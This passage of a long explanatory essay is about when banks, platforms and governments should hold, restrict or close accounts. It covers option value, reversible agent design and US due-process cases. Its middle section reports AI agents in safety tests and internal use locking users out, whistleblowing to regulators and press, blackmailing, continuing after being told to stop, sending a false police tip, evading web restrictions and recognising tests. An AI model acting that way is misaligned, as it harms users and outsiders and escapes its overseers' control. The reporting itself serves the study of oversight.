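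Government agencies have the same problem. HMRC estimated that the first stage of its expanded child benefit scheme saved £60 million. By April 2026, it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about 23 pence for each family whose payments it had wrongly stopped. Fines and compensation could bring an institution's costs closer to the harm it does, but HMRC paid only people who could show financial loss or distress. When victims have to come forward and prove their losses, the institution never pays for most of the harm.

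## When should it pause or restrict an account instead of closing it?

A bank that is 47.5% sure of fraud is not sure enough to close the account, but it can restrict the account briefly while it finds out more. Economists worked out the value of this kind of delay in the 1970s while studying decisions to develop wild land.

### The value of waiting

A planner who builds on a wilderness can't undo it, but one who waits can still build next year, when people may know more about what the land is worth. Waiting therefore has value beyond this year's benefits from leaving the land alone, because it keeps both choices open. This extra value is now known as option value. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) showed that a planner who ignores it will build too readily.

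Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, restate the result that the chance to learn more favours delay when a choice is all or nothing, can't be undone and has uncertain benefits. This holds even if waiting has drawbacks, and even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Economists have disagreed about whether it also holds when the choice is a matter of degree, and Narain and her colleagues argue that it usually does. Closing an account is all or nothing, so the original result applies.

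In the earlier example, fraud put $500 at risk, while an innocent owner would lose $5,000 if the account were closed or $25 a day if it were put on hold. Suppose a reviewer decides after two days whether to close or release the account, and is wrong 5% of the time for both innocent and guilty owners.

| Choice | Expected harm to an innocent owner | Expected fraud loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close now | $2,625.00 | $0 | $2,625.00 |
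| Do nothing | $0 | $237.50 | $237.50 |
| Hold for two days, then review | $157.50 | $11.88 | $169.38 |

The hold is the cheapest choice, but only if it is short. Each day adds $13.13 (a 52.5% chance that the owner is innocent, times $25), and the reviewer's mistakes add $143.13 however long the hold lasts. For a hold of d days:

expected cost = $13.13 × d + $143.13

After about seven days the total passes $237.50, and the bank would have done better to ignore the flag.

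The bank has to set that deadline in advance, because each extension can seem reasonable at the time. By day seven, the harm of the first week has already happened, so if the reviewer promises an answer tomorrow, waiting one more day seems to add little harm. A bank that decides day by day could keep an innocent customer waiting for weeks.

The quality of the review matters even more than its speed. If the reviewer erred 10% of the time, a finding of fraud would raise the probability of fraud to only about 89%, still below the 91% threshold for closure. Since the bank shouldn't close the account whatever the reviewer found, it would have no reason to hold the account while waiting for the review.

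The example also assumes that each day of a hold does the same harm. But if the hold makes an innocent customer miss a rent payment, a late fee of about $130 is enough to make even the two-day hold worse than doing nothing.

Someone also has to be responsible for ending the hold. *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt, 2026) proposes that every held payment have a responsible employee and a substitute, a permitted next step, and deadlines for the review and for updating the customer. If the deadline passes, the case goes to someone more senior, but the payment stays on hold. Keeping it on hold is sensible when nobody has confirmed that the bank has authority to make the payment. For a hold based only on suspicion, the same rule would let a backlog extend a two-day hold to two months. In the $500 example, the bank should release the account at the deadline, because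 releasing it does far less expected harm than closing it.

### A ladder of measures

Between ignoring a flag and closing an account, a company has several options.

| Measure | What it stops | What the owner can still do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra identity check | A thief who lacks the owner's phone or documents | Everything, after passing | The owner is the fraudster, or a scammer is coaching the owner |
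| Hold on one payment | That payment | Spend the rest of the money | More suspicious payments follow |
| Limited features | One kind of activity, such as adding new payees | Everything else | The abuse moves to another feature |
| Read-only access | All posts and payments | Log in, read messages and save files | A thief can still read private data |
| Suspension | All use of the account | Appeal | An innocent owner loses everything the account gave access to |
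| Closure with delayed deletion | All use, for good | Appeal or ask for data until the deletion date | An offender can open a new account |

The company should usually choose the mildest measure that would stop the harm it suspects. Mild measures can be common because, under the threshold formula, they require little certainty. If an identity check causes an honest customer $1 worth of trouble and would prevent a $500 theft, the bank needs to be only 0.2% sure before asking for one. In 2021, Bank of America replaced its freezes with milder blocks that cardholders could lift by proving who they were.

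A restriction short of closure has to fit the suspected abuse. Bans on live broadcasting did not stop the Instagram user who threatened a journalist, but read-only access would have. Read-only access would be a poor choice for a hijacked mailbox, though, because a thief can do a lot of damage just by reading password-reset emails.

The order of the ladder is also only approximate, since a hold on one payment can be severe if the payment is someone's wages.

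### What the customer keeps

A restriction does less harm if the customer can still buy food and pay rent. Since July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to order banks to restrict the accounts of people they reasonably believe are about to send money to scammers, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025). An order blocks outgoing transfers, cash machine use and credit. To get money for daily expenses and bills, the person has to apply to the police, who decide case by case (Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Framework for restriction orders under Protection from Scams Act 2025*). An order lasts up to 30 days and the police can renew it up to five times (The Standard), so the restrictions can last about six months.

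A bank could make a small allowance available automatically, because applying for grocery money is a lot to ask of someone who has just lost access to their accounts. In the hold example, an allowance of $100 a week would add at most $47.50 a week to the expected fraud loss. If it cut the harm to an innocent owner from $25 a day to $5, the expected harm would fall by $73.50 a week. The bank could also let through regular payments to an existing landlord or electricity company, since a thief gains little by paying the victim's bills.

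For accounts that hold files and photographs, the equivalent safeguard is to give the owner a copy of the data, so that a mistaken deletion doesn't destroy everything. The company needs to verify who is asking, or it may give a thief the whole archive, and it can't return illegal material. If it isn't yet sure who the owner is, it can keep the data until it is. It should also pause any scheduled deletion while an appeal is pending.

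### When delay is the irreversible choice

Option value can also favour immediate action, when the action can be reversed but the harm from waiting may not be. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, considered a lake that pollution may damage permanently. An authority can stop the pollution and allow it again if it learns that the lake was safe, but if it waits, the trout may die out and not return even when the water is cleaner.

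The recipient of an instant payment can move the money on before anyone investigates. If $50,000 were about to leave the account in the example, doing nothing would cost $23,750 in expectation. Closing the account would still cost $2,625, and a two-day hold with a review would cost about $1,345. The bank should therefore place a hold immediately.

Since October 15, 2025, Singapore's major banks have rejected or delayed payments when more than half the balance of an account holding at least S$50,000 leaves within 24 hours. Delayed payments are released after 24 hours, and customers can't opt out, according to OCBC's *Shared Responsibility Framework*. The delay gives a scam victim time to cancel. finews.asia's *Singapore Banks Roll Out New Safeguards* reports that the banks' association called it a "cognitive break".

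The rule doesn't involve judging who is honest, so it also affects people buying shares or moving their own savings. Fintech News Singapore reported that one customer complained about a hold on a transfer to their own account at another bank. An academic quoted in CNA's *Banks could hold or stop transfers to fight fraud* suggested that people who want more flexibility keep a second account below S$50,000. That would avoid the delay but also remove the protection. People who have less than S$50,000 don't get this protection at all.

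A day is also too short for some victims. A person who believes they are helping the police or a fiancé may simply wait for the payment to go through. Singapore's longer police orders are for people like this, and a minister said the aim was to "buy the police more time to engage and convince the individual".

If someone uses an account to threaten a person's life, the platform can suspend it immediately to prevent further threats, which a hold on payments wouldn't do. The platform also has to remove the existing threats, keep the evidence and perhaps contact the police. It rarely needs to close the account that day, because a suspension stops everything that closure would.

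### Making an agent's actions recoverable

An AI agent that can freeze accounts needs similar pauses in its own software. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always erase what an agent has read or concluded, but can only partly undo what the agent has done in the world.

The simplest aid is an undo log, which records the state before each change so that the software can restore it. Where that is impossible, a compensating action may offset the change, as a refund offsets a payment. In 1987, database researchers developed a method called a saga, in which a long task that fails halfway triggers compensating actions for the steps already completed. *POLAR* (2026) describes several systems that adapt sagas to AI agents, and its own method looks for a way to undo an action before the agent takes it.

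Some actions can't be undone. A bank can lift a freeze, but it can't unsend an email accusing the customer of fraud. A staged commit keeps such messages in a queue until the rest of the task has succeeded. The software can also add a cancellation window, a fixed wait during which someone can still stop the message.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested a staged commit on 500 messages that should never have gone out, for instance because an earlier step had failed. The staged commit stopped all 500, while software that relied on compensating actions let out 400. Both delivered every legitimate message. But when the researchers deliberately mislabelled irreversible messages as reversible, the staged commit let out 300 of 500. An engineer could easily make the same mistake with account suspensions, because the database entry is easy to change back. The system also doesn't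 judge whether an action is deserved, so it would send a false accusation if every step ran smoothly.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks a whole task before any of it takes effect. The agent works on a copy of the files, and the software holds back outgoing messages until it has checked the combined result. In 45 tasks built for the paper, harmless-looking steps added up to a harmful action. An ordinary agent carried out the harmful action in all 45, existing kinds of safeguards stopped 14 in time, and the new system stopped all of them. In one task, a clean-up command would have deleted many files that the agent had permission to change. The software counted the pending deletions and discarded them because they exceeded a limit. A similar limit on suspensions could make a system wait for approval before it acts against many accounts at once.

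This protection covers only actions that pass through the software, and it ends once a message has been sent. The average task also took 23% longer when a person approved every risky step.

Restoring an account exactly is hard. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements: the software must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must be able to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A bank that freezes an account may meet the first two, but it fails the third as soon as a rent payment to a landlord bounces. In their file tests, restoring an old copy also erased edits that someone else had made after the agent's change. Similarly, a platform that restored a suspended account from an old backup could lose messages that had arrived since.

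People also disagree about what counts as reversible. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five levels. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the rest were more cautious.

Being able to undo an action can make agents less careful. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling a booking for a customer whose name matched two records. When they gave 13 older models a way to undo their changes, models that had previously held back acted more often. Of the 12 that acted despite a sign of a second match, 11 told the user about it in no more than half of those runs. Users can't ask for a reversal if they don't know that something may be wrong.

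The same study shows how an agent could freeze the wrong person's account. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the search returned that customer first, older models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. Requiring the right street as well largely solved the problem. The newest Claude and GPT models investigated whenever the search results showed that a second match existed, and then never acted without asking. But when the results gave no sign of a second match, they went ahead at least 93% of the time.

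A correct decision can also go out of date before the software carries it out. A customer might pass an identity check an hour after the agent decides to close the account. The software should therefore check again just before it acts. Kurz and colleagues found that in 123 simulated cases where an up-to-date check blocked a payment, relying on the earlier check let 23 of the payments through. But Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* that a record can change while the action remains safe, so software that stops at every update will block good actions too.

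Agents may also repeat an action, such as sending a refund, when they don't know whether the first attempt worked. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites a study in which leading agents did this in 56–74% of such cases. Giving each request a unique label, so the receiving system can recognise duplicates, cut one repeat rate from 28% to 4%.

Few developers describe any of these protections publicly. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 papers and technical documents about agents. It found clear monitoring records in 37, a clear means of recovery in two and a way for people to challenge an action in one. Some developers may have protections they haven't published.

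### Training agents to avoid irreversible actions

Researchers have also tried to make agents cautious through training. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) included a puzzle in which an agent has to push a box out of its way. The agent's reward didn't depend on where the box ended up, but the researchers took 10 points off a separate score if the box was stuck in a corner. The reward alone gave the agent no reason to take the longer route, which left the box where it could be pushed back.

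One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward. *Learning to Undo* (2025) uses a simple version:

adjusted reward = r − λ(1 − Φ)

Here r is the ordinary reward, Φ is the agent's estimate of how reversible the action is, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for irreversibility. A fully reversible action has a Φ of 1 and receives no penalty.

Deciding what the agent should preserve is harder. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) penalises an agent for making possible future situations unreachable. It warns that a simpler version, which compares everything with the starting point, can give the agent a reason to interfere with changes that other people or nature cause. The simpler version also treats small and large irreversible losses alike. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) adds a human who resets the agent when it gets stuck and labels which situations it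 could not have escaped. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that adjusts as the agent works, and gives mathematical guarantees about how often the agent breaks its limits.

Methods that penalize an agent for changes it can't undo would need to be modified before they could protect customers. A penalty based on what the agent can restore would treat a suspension as harmless because the agent can lift it, even if the customer has lost a business by then. If the penalty compares each action with doing nothing, it also gives the agent no reason to stop a thief from emptying an account. Designers would have to measure what the customer can recover and also count losses from inaction.

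Current language models can often work out that a step is irreversible, but they don't reliably stop to do so. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on puzzles in which reading certain records permanently removed an option the agent needed. The models read such a record in a quarter to three quarters of attempts. For three of the four, a one-sentence reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of these mistakes, and repeating it on every record prevented most of them. The puzzles are very different from banking, but the results suggest putting a reminder on the button that closes an account as well as in the agent's general instructions.

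## What do general-purpose AI agents do when they can act against people?

General-purpose AI models have sometimes locked people out without being asked to, unlike the software that banks and platforms built for that purpose. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card, a report on how it had tested the model. In some of those tests, Claude locked users out of computer systems and reported them to the authorities.

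### The drug company test

Anthropic found that Claude frequently took drastic steps against users who were doing something seriously wrong, including locking them out and sending mass emails to journalists and law enforcement. It did this when it could run commands on a computer and its standing instructions included a phrase such as "take initiative", "act boldly" or "consider your impact". Subtler instructions produced similar but somewhat milder behaviour.

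In the transcript that Anthropic published, Claude managed information for a simulated drug company. Its instructions were to follow its conscience even if that conflicted with routine procedures. A simulated user asked a simple question only loosely related to any fraud. While answering it, Claude found documents showing that executives planned to hide 55 serious medical events from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and destroy the original data. Claude emailed the FDA and the health department's inspector general, and copied in the news organisation ProPublica. It did all this in a single turn, before the user could intervene.

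According to the email, the company would destroy the data on November 14. That was a reason to hurry, but Claude could still have raised the matter with the user first. Asking would have achieved little if the user was part of the fraud.

Anthropic wrote that such whistleblowing is "perhaps appropriate in principle" but could misfire if the agent has incomplete or misleading information. These tests can't show how often Claude would accuse innocent users, because the scenarios were designed to contain real wrongdoing and included none.

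Anthropic also used software to search 414 test transcripts for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 cases for Opus 4, 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4. Older models therefore did this too, and Sonnet 4, which came out alongside Opus 4, did it least. The counts cover any surprising action, so they don't show how many were aimed at people.

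A bank could easily recreate the three conditions by accident. It might give an anti-fraud agent access to customer accounts, show it files on suspected criminals and tell it to act boldly to protect honest customers. Anthropic advised users to be careful with such instructions.

### What later tests found

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether models from several developers would harm people or companies in simulated workplaces, for example by blackmail. The models often did so even when directly told not to. At the time, Anthropic had seen no evidence of this in real use.

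Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. But in a 2026 follow-up, it described agents that acted against a user's instructions in less dramatic ways, such as altering records, hiding a code change or mislabelling a transcript. For someone with a frozen account, an altered record could be worse than a threat, because an employee who reviewed the case later would probably trust the record.

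The same follow-up lists "coaching a human proxy" as a failure. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described Claude doing something similar in a simulation where Anthropic was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the alarm, and a fictional version of chief executive Dario Amodei looked at the evidence and told it to stop. Claude kept raising the issue and coached an employee on how to blow the whistle.

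This is a milder step than emailing the FDA, because the employee could check the facts, ask colleagues and decide to do nothing. But Claude had still disobeyed an instruction, and a persuasive agent might leave the employee with less choice than they appear to have. The lead researcher thought the findings exposed serious gaps in control and accountability.

Anthropic's system cards for later models are more reassuring overall. Anthropic found "low rates of undesirable behavior" in Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. But its successor, Opus 4.6, sent emails without permission in some tests, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, which covers a February 2026 report.

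Good test results are hard to interpret when a model can detect that it is being tested. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, on a set of tests that gave the model chances to attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Haiku often wrote that the situation looked like a test, so Anthropic didn't trust the results and chose not to publish them in full. In the 2025 study, Claude behaved worse when it had written that the situation was real. A company that relies on test results alone could underestimate how badly an agent will behave with real customers.

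The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the model connected to the real internet, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic uses in its general releases were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It did so while trying to finish its task, not to punish anyone.

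### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set the model to work "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", and one of these pages had a police tip form.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip. Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene and asked the police to get in touch, although the page contained no description of a killer. According to the same source, Anthropic's instructions failed because they banned the model from logging in anywhere, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything "destructive", but did not rule out filling in and submitting forms.

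The word "destructive" might have covered a false murder tip, but the model had to infer that. A list of permitted actions would have been safer than a list of forbidden ones, because it would have ruled out any action nobody had thought of.

The website's spam filter caught the tip, so it never reached an investigator. Anthropic didn't find it until September 28, 72 days later, according to *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026). It told the police on October 7, according to *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026), though Landymore gives October 8. The police called the delay "unacceptable". If an agent wrongly froze a customer's account and nobody noticed for 72 days, the customer could miss two monthly rent payments.

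The case suggests that an agent can send false information to the police during a routine exercise, and that its developer may take months to notice. It is weak evidence about how agents treat suspected wrongdoers, because the tip named no suspect and Claude had no apparent reason to think anyone in particular was guilty.

Anthropic disclosed the tip on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with three other kinds of unintended action. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact "minimal".

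It called most of these cases "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping", as quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). An agent that does this would be risky in a fraud department. If it couldn't freeze an account because a required check had failed, it might look for another way to block the customer's access to their money.

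Anthropic found most of the cases in a review of transcripts that began in July 2026. It looked first at hacking tests, then at other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company did not say how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it had reviewed, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. The review was still under way when the report came out.

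Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. Its new tools blocked every case in the report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that detects attempts to break out of a test environment, blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. A company could run a similar check before an AI agent closes an account.

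### How often agents stop before doing damage

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, gives Anthropic's main figures on how often its models take destructive actions in coding work. In one test, researchers wrote the beginning of the model's response, which can draw out bad behaviour because models tend to continue as they have started. Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18–25% of attempts, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6.

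On another measure, Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time and the older Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time. Newer models are improving, but a company that quoted only the 0.8% would mislead readers about what the same model does once it has begun to act wrongly.

Anthropic also monitored Mythos Preview's work outside these tests and found that the model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. That rate is low, but it would still allow up to 10,000 cases in every 100 million responses.

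These tests mostly cover what an agent does to code and files. An agent could pass them all and still misjudge an account suspension, because it can't see the harm to the customer. In the puzzles described earlier, where reading a record permanently removed an option, even the newest models often failed to stop, although reminders helped.

### What developers tell their models

The January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, largely rules out what Opus 4 did at the simulated drug company. Anthropic accepts that an AI could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders once it has exhausted its other options. But it doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough for this yet, and asks Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. Claude may still object or refuse to continue the work.

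OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. The versions published in late 2025 prohibit a model from setting itself up as an enforcer of law or morality, for example through whistleblowing or vigilantism. Singapore's government published a framework for AI agents in January 2026, but it addresses the organisations that use agents rather than the models.

Guidance from Anthropic, OpenAI and Singapore calls for an agent to ask before it does something drastic. Anthropic tells Claude that pausing for human confirmation is usually most worth the delay just before a destructive action. OpenAI wants its models to stay within the scope the user has agreed to and to be careful about side effects, especially irreversible ones. Singapore's framework advises organisations to decide in advance which actions, such as deleting data or making payments, need a person's approval.

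The Singaporean approach is the easiest to enforce, since ordinary software can block a payment until somebody approves it. The two companies' rules work only if the model identifies an action as drastic. But a company using a fixed list might leave account freezes off it because an employee can lift a freeze with one click.

The documents differ more on time pressure. Anthropic asks Claude to be sceptical of claims that something is urgent and to consider whether the claim is worth reporting, which makes sense because scammers often use urgency. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told models that saw signs of imminent harm to offer safety information or discourage the act, but never to threaten to report the user. Under Singapore's approach, an agent can't skip an approval even when time is short, so the organisation needs someone available to give it.

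Neither company wrote its rules mainly for an agent that sees a thief emptying an account. A bank that wants the agent to place a brief hold in that case should give it the authority beforehand, so the agent doesn't have to decide during a theft whether the situation is urgent enough to break a rule.

Anthropic distinguishes between those whose instructions Claude follows, such as the business deploying it, and everyone else. It says Claude should still care about the interests of the second group, and should not harm or deceive them on a client's behalf. A customer under investigation by a bank's agent would normally be in this group, and might have no chance to speak to the agent. OpenAI protects outsiders mainly through its general limits on harm and illegal activity, while Singapore's framework makes organisations and their staff answerable for what their agents do. None of these documents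 gives the customer a legal right to an explanation or an appeal.

Rules also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. Haiku 4.5 came out before the January 2026 constitution, so its false tip is weak evidence about whether the newer rules work. But Mythos 5, a later model, still took unsanctioned actions in the British tests.

### Should an agent ever act alone against a wrongdoer?

The case for letting an agent act alone is clearest when the person it would normally ask is the suspect. At the simulated drug company, warning the wrong executive might only have made the company destroy the data sooner. If the documents were genuine, patients could have died while Claude waited for permission. A human employee who found the same memo might well have gone to the regulator, and many people would have admired them for it. The threshold formula also supports acting, because the possible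 loss is so large.

One reply is that an agent usually sees only a small part of the situation. A memo about removing cases from a trial might look like fraud to an agent that hasn't seen the legitimate reason for removing them. Serious fraud is also rare, so even an accurate agent could report mostly innocent companies, just as the hypothetical bank's detector flagged mostly innocent customers.

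O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* argues that these false positives would harm people who are merely curious or who think differently from the model and its makers. A novelist researching poisons is one example.

Someone could also plant the evidence that an agent acts on. In *Claude 4 You*, the blogger thezvi noted that Opus 4 might alert the authorities or cut off a user's access if someone fooled it into believing that the user was doing something terrible. A dishonest employee could put a forged memo where the agent would find it and let the agent lock out a rival. The more drastic the agent's response, the more useful this trick is. Many agents can't check a memo by calling the person who supposedly wrote it, as a human could.

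The third reply is that copies of the same model tend to make the same mistake. Suppose 10,000 companies use a harmless accounting practice that looks a little like fraud. If each company has a different human accountant with an independent 1% chance of wrongly reporting it, about 100 companies will be falsely reported. If all the companies instead use the same model, and there is a 1% chance that the practice leads it to report them, the expected number of false reports is still 100, but either all 10,000 companies are reported or none are.

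Correlated errors don't make the average outcome worse in this example, but they are much harder to stop. When accountants make scattered errors, regulators can learn from the first few cases, but copies of a model could all send their reports on the same morning. The false tip in Philadelphia, a single message, went unnoticed for more than two months.

These replies are much weaker when the action is mild. An agent that finds a suspicious memo could refuse to continue, keep a copy of the evidence or place a short hold on one payment, and a mistake would usually do little lasting harm. The company could also name a second person in advance, perhaps in its legal department, for the agent to alert when the user is the suspect. Software with a staged commit could hold any email to outsiders until that person had read it.

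This arrangement would handle one dishonest employee. It would fail if the people receiving the alerts were also hiding the side effects, as the executives were at the simulated drug company. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules, the agent could then refuse to help but could not contact the FDA, so some real frauds would continue.

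## What must a government do before it cuts someone off?

A government agency that stops someone's payments has to follow constitutional rules that rarely apply to a company. In the United States, the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments prohibit the government from taking a person's property without "due process of law". Courts read this as requiring the agency to give the person notice of what it plans to do and why, and some kind of hearing. A benefit counts as property if the law entitles the person to it. The main dispute has been whether the hearing must come before the money stops.

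### Two answers from the Supreme Court

In 1968, New York City's welfare office adopted a procedure that gave people seven days' notice before it ended their payments. They could object in writing, but they couldn't speak to the official who made the final decision. They could get a full hearing only after the payments had stopped, and those who won received the payments they had missed.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court required a hearing before the government stops someone's welfare benefits. Welfare pays for food and rent, so stopping it during a dispute may take away "the very means by which to live while he waits". Having to search for food also makes it harder for someone to challenge the decision.

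The hearing could be informal, but the recipient had to know the reasons in advance and be able to speak, question witnesses and bring a lawyer. The state didn't have to pay for the lawyer. An official who had not made the original decision had to rule on the evidence presented and give reasons.

Justice Hugo Black objected that the state would have to keep paying people it believed were cheating, and could seldom get the money back. The majority accepted that cost because it thought cutting off an eligible person was worse. In the threshold formula, H is much larger than L for someone on welfare. Black also predicted that officials would investigate new applicants for longer before paying them anything, which would hurt eligible people too.

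Six years later the Court declined to extend this protection to disability benefits. George Eldridge had received them for anxiety and a back condition. The state agency sent him a questionnaire, consulted his doctor and a psychiatrist, and then wrote to him that it thought he had recovered, giving its reasons and inviting more evidence. He disagreed by letter, and his payments stopped. People in his position could get a hearing afterwards, but the decision took more than a year.

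The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) upheld this procedure and set out what judges should weigh:

- the person's interest in whatever the government is taking away
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

The majority reasoned that disability benefits don't depend on being poor, and that doctors' reports settle most cases better than oral testimony would. Eldridge would also get full back pay if he won. Justice William Brennan dissented, noting that the Eldridges had already lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

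Even so, Eldridge received reasons, a summary of the evidence and a chance to respond before he lost any money. An agency that freezes someone's benefits because of a flag it doesn't explain gives that person less protection than the procedure the Court upheld.

### Weighing an automated benefit freeze

Suppose a state's software flags 10,000 people a year who each receive $300 a week, and the state stops paying them immediately. 6,000 of them are ineligible, and the 4,000 who are eligible wait ten weeks for their money. Under a proposed safeguard, the agency would send a letter describing the problem, allow two weeks for a reply and offer a call with a caseworker before stopping payment.

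The private interest depends on what the money is for and how long the family goes without it. If only poor people qualify for the benefit, *Goldberg* requires a hearing before the government cuts it off. Unemployment insurance is less clear, because claimants don't have to be poor but have just lost their wages.

Under *Mathews*, judges assess the risk of error across the "generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". This test suits automated systems because the software treats everyone alike and the agency can measure how often it is wrong. Here, the software is wrong in 40% of the cases it flags. If the letter and the call clear three quarters of the people wrongly flagged, they spare 3,000 families a wrongful freeze.

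Parties can disagree about which error rate to use. In Eldridge's case, the two sides offered figures from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending largely on whether they counted all terminations or only those that people had appealed. The Court considered the figures relevant but not decisive.

The government's interest is mostly financial. At $60 of staff time per case, the safeguard costs $600,000. The state also pays two more weeks of benefits to 6,000 ineligible people, which costs $3.6 million if it recovers none of the money. The total is $4.2 million, or $1,400 for each family spared. Ten weeks without income could easily do more than $1,400 of harm to a family that rents its home.

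Inaccurate software strengthens the case for a hearing. If the software were wrong about 93% of the people it flagged, the same safeguard would cost only about $146 per family. It would protect far more innocent people, and the state would pay fewer ineligible ones while it checked.

Judges don't usually do this calculation. Under *Mathews*, they must also give "substantial weight" to officials' good-faith belief that their procedures are fair. That belief deserves less weight if the officials have never measured how often their software is wrong.

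### Acting first and hearing later

The government may sometimes act before a hearing if it has an important reason to hurry and good evidence that the action is justified. The leading cases involve a racehorse and a bank president.

After a horse trained by John Barchi finished second in a New York harness race in June 1976, a urine test detected a drug. Barchi denied any involvement, and two lie-detector tests supported him, but the state suspended his licence for 15 days. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the state could suspend him before holding a hearing because it had probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that someone had drugged the horse and that Barchi had at least been careless. A testing official's finding was enough evidence for a temporary suspension, even though nobody had yet challenged it.

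Barchi won because his hearing could come too late. New York law set no deadline for the hearing and gave officials 30 days after the hearing to decide, so he was likely to serve his whole suspension before the state had to prove anything. The Court required a hearing that would begin and end "without appreciable delay".

In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a longer wait. A grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether the evidence justifies criminal charges, had indicted the president of an Iowa bank for making false statements to regulators. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, then suspended him. The law gave the agency up to 90 days to reach a decision after he asked for a hearing.

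The Court judged a delay by how much it hurt the person, why the government needed it and how likely the suspension was to be a mistake. The indictment counted heavily because an independent body had already looked at the evidence. The Court also thought haste could hurt the banker, since an agency in doubt might leave the suspension in place. In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court similarly held that an arrest and criminal charges justified suspending a state employee without pay before a hearing.

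An agency's own fraud score is weaker evidence than an indictment, because no independent body has examined the case. A well-tested match against reliable records might be comparable to Barchi's urine test. Courts have never set a percentage for probable cause, but software that is wrong nine times out of ten could hardly establish it. The *Mallen* test also favours a much shorter delay for a benefit freeze, because each week does more damage, the delay is usually due to a backlog, and the risk of a mistake may be high.

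The most useful case on notice began with a dispute over electricity bills. Willie and Mary Craft bought a former duplex in Memphis that still had two sets of meters. The city's utility sent them two bills and cut off their service five times in about a year. Mary Craft repeatedly missed work to visit its offices, but nobody there explained the problem or told her who could fix it.

In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a utility warning customers to pay or lose service also had to tell them how to dispute a bill, including where to go, at what hours and whom to see. Before the cutoff, it had to let them meet an employee with the authority to correct a mistake. A support agent, human or AI, who can only repeat the reason for a decision would not satisfy this rule.

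The utility argued that customers could sue. The Court replied that the sums were usually too small to justify hiring a lawyer, and that losing heat or water even briefly was a "uniquely final deprivation". It also considered the risk of error significant because utilities depended on computers, and cited a New York case in which 16% of the complaints that the state's regulator investigated led to corrections in the customer's favour. Three dissenting justices thought the ruling trivialised the Constitution, arguing that a homeowner knows how to complain about a bill.

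### Michigan's automated fraud findings

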